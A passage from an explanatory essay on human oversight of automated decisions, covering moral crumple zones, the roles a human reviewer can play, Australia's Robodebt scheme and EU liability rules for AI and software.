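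The right in Article 22 of the GDPR covers only certain solely automated decisions, and people need to know the reasons for a decision to use that right well. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that recent case law of the EU Court of Justice requires an explanation complete enough for people to verify the decision's accuracy.

Campaigners for a weapons treaty have pointed out that a person under attack cannot contest the decision, so any protection human judgement offers must come before the shot. This is the best reason to require more of a human decider in war than in a bank, and it does not depend on any theory of dignity.

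Civilian decisions that are hard to reverse, such as deportations and evictions, are closer to the military case. The person needs a hearing before the decision takes effect, with a reviewer who can stop it. A right to contest decisions is also a poor safeguard if few people use it. Most defendants in debt cases in Los Angeles never respond, and a bank can expect that many of the applicants it refuses won't contest the refusal.

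### Blame for the nearest human

Accountability is another common reason for keeping a person involved, but that person can be blamed for failures they had little control over. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the nearest human operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology.

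One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A pipe blockage shut down the reactor, and a relief valve then jammed open, so cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so operators relied on a misleading reading, thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made a serious mistake, but other people had designed the control room, put off repairs and skimped on maintenance.

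Elish opens with a newer case, from 2018, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and in 2023 the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been looking at a phone, so she was partly to blame. But Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and had left one person to watch a car that rarely required intervention.

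Crootof and colleagues describe a military example that involved no weapon. In 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. Its touch-screen steering let control pass between stations, and the notice showing which station had control was so small that the helmsmen missed it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, but he later pleaded guilty to a lesser offence. The Navy committed almost half a billion dollars to a modified version of the steering system.

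The military problem can also arise in an office, usually with milder consequences, because in both settings managers control the workload and the system's design, while the reviewer's name is on the decision. A caseworker who approves a wrong suspension of benefits may face an angry claimant and a disciplinary hearing, while the supplier sells the software to another city.

### Nine jobs for one person

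Crootof and colleagues think that regulators often go wrong before they choose a reviewer, because they have not decided what the reviewer is for. They list nine possible roles. The table applies these to an air-defence crew and a loan office:

| Role | Air-defence crew | Loan office |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Notice that a "missile" is a friendly aircraft | Notice that Marta was in hospital |
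| Resilience | Take over when the software fails | Process applications by hand during a breakdown |
| Justificatory | Explain the attack to an inquiry | Explain the refusal to Marta |
| Dignitary | Weigh the life of the person in the aircraft | Treat Marta as more than a profile |
| Accountability | Answer for a wrong attack | Answer for a wrong refusal |
| Stand-in | Reassure the public that somebody is there | Reassure the regulator that somebody is there |
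| Friction | Delay an attack long enough to think | Limit how fast the bank can refuse people |
| "Warm body" | Keep soldiers in work | Keep clerks in work |
| Interface | Connect commanders to the system | Help applicants use the system |

The roles need different people and conditions. A clerk can fill the "warm body" role just by being present, but needs time and evidence to correct mistakes. Roles can also conflict. Friction, which slows decisions, is useful in a bank that might refuse thousands of people in an hour, but could be fatal when a real missile is approaching. A law that requires "human oversight" without specifying a role lets an organisation choose the cheapest one, which is often the stand-in.

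Regulators also fall into what Crootof and colleagues call the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists, popular among engineers since the 1950s, of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They assume that combining a fast, consistent machine with a person who understands context will give the best of both, and overlook how automation changes the person's job. A loan officer who used to interview applicants now watches a screen, gets less practice at judging people and has to stay alert for rare mistakes, which humans do badly. The officer may slow the software down and still be too inattentive to catch its mistakes.

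Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the whole system of people and machines, as they do with railways and nuclear reactors. For a loan office, this would mean rules on screen design, training and staffing as well as a requirement for a reviewer. Their criticism applies fully to a law that requires only "a human being". It applies less to Article 14 of the EU AI Act than to the 2021 draft they examined, because the final Act also gives employers duties on training and support.

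### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme is a good test of these ideas because much of the record is public. From 2015 the government compared the income welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. If the two did not match, the system sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct their income. If the person did not reply or could not supply old payslips, the software often spread the annual income evenly over the year and used the result to calculate a debt.

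A student might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose the job and receive benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging that income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would treat the student as having earned that amount while reporting no income, and would calculate a debt for benefits to which the student had been fully entitled.

The software did the matching and the arithmetic and sent many of the notices. Officials had decided that an average could prove a debt, and that recipients, not the agency, should have to find the missing payslips. Before that, staff had checked many mismatches with employers. Officials went ahead even though government lawyers had doubted the method's legality in 2014. By late 2016 the agency was starting about 20,000 reviews a week, roughly as many as it used to do in a year.

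Having staff telephone employers would have made a large difference, but having them approve each debt would have made little if they had to apply the same rule. In the terms of Crootof and colleagues, the government removed people who played a corrective role and also provided friction. They describe a similar scandal in Michigan, where software accused people of unemployment fraud. An audit found that 93 percent of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those with a human reviewer. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, but even a 44 percent error rate is dreadful. The state responded by promising to involve a human in every fraud finding.

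Australians had a right to contest their debts, and some used it successfully. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled several times that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, so the rulings were never published, and the agency kept using the method on everyone else. The government conceded only in November 2019, in a Federal Court test case. A right to contest can correct one decision and leave the policy behind it unchanged, so people also need public rulings and a regulator or court that can stop the whole practice.

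By then the government had claimed more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. It repaid the money and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, then another A$475 million in September 2025. Repayment came too late for some people, including the sons of two mothers who told a royal commission that their sons had died by suicide after the agency pursued them for debts.

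Robodebt does not fit Elish's pattern exactly. Front-line staff took the angry calls, but in 2023 the royal commission placed the main responsibility on ministers and senior officials. A later inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. The nickname, however, suggests that a robot was at fault for what was a human policy. The public can blame software for what people decided, just as it can blame an operator for what software did. If each debt notice had required a signature, the public could also have blamed the people who signed, though they would have deserved it least.

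### Who is liable now

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people suing over harm caused by someone's fault in building or using an AI system. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the fault had led to the harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

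The Commission's proposal would have helped Marta little if a clerk had refused her. The Commission did not intend to cover harm that followed from a human assessment in which the software only gave advice, because it thought such harm was easy enough to trace to a person. That is true if the clerk really made the decision, but if the clerk just followed the score, tracing the harm to the clerk would have directed attention away from the software that caused it. The clerk's token review might still have put the case outside the proposal's scope.

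The EU kept its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which governments must put it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a developer can be liable for a defect even without fault. Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

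If a defective diagnostic tool misreads a scan and the patient is injured, the patient can sue the developer even if a doctor approved the result. The doctor's mistake does not reduce the developer's liability to the patient. This protects against moral crumple zones, but the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. A refused loan, a lost job or discrimination does not count by itself.

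Marta would have to rely on other laws. The GDPR entitles people to compensation, including for distress, from an organisation that harmed them by breaching the regulation. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that an organisation cannot escape liability simply by blaming an employee who ignored its instructions. Marta would still have to prove that there was a breach and that it harmed her. If a clerk had considered her application properly but judged it badly, there might be no breach of Article 22. National laws on negligence or discrimination might help her, but the AI Act gives her no separate right to compensation.

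In Europe, the bank or the developer will normally pay for a civilian mistake, and the clerk mainly risks losing a job. In the United States, Crootof and colleagues find that judges regularly attribute accidents involving robots to the human in the loop. Soldiers everywhere face greater legal risk, because criminal law holds individuals responsible. Heyns suggested in 2013 that autonomous weapons might require more emphasis on state responsibility. Victims of an unlawful strike still have no equivalent of the new product rules, and can rarely sue the state that fired the weapon.
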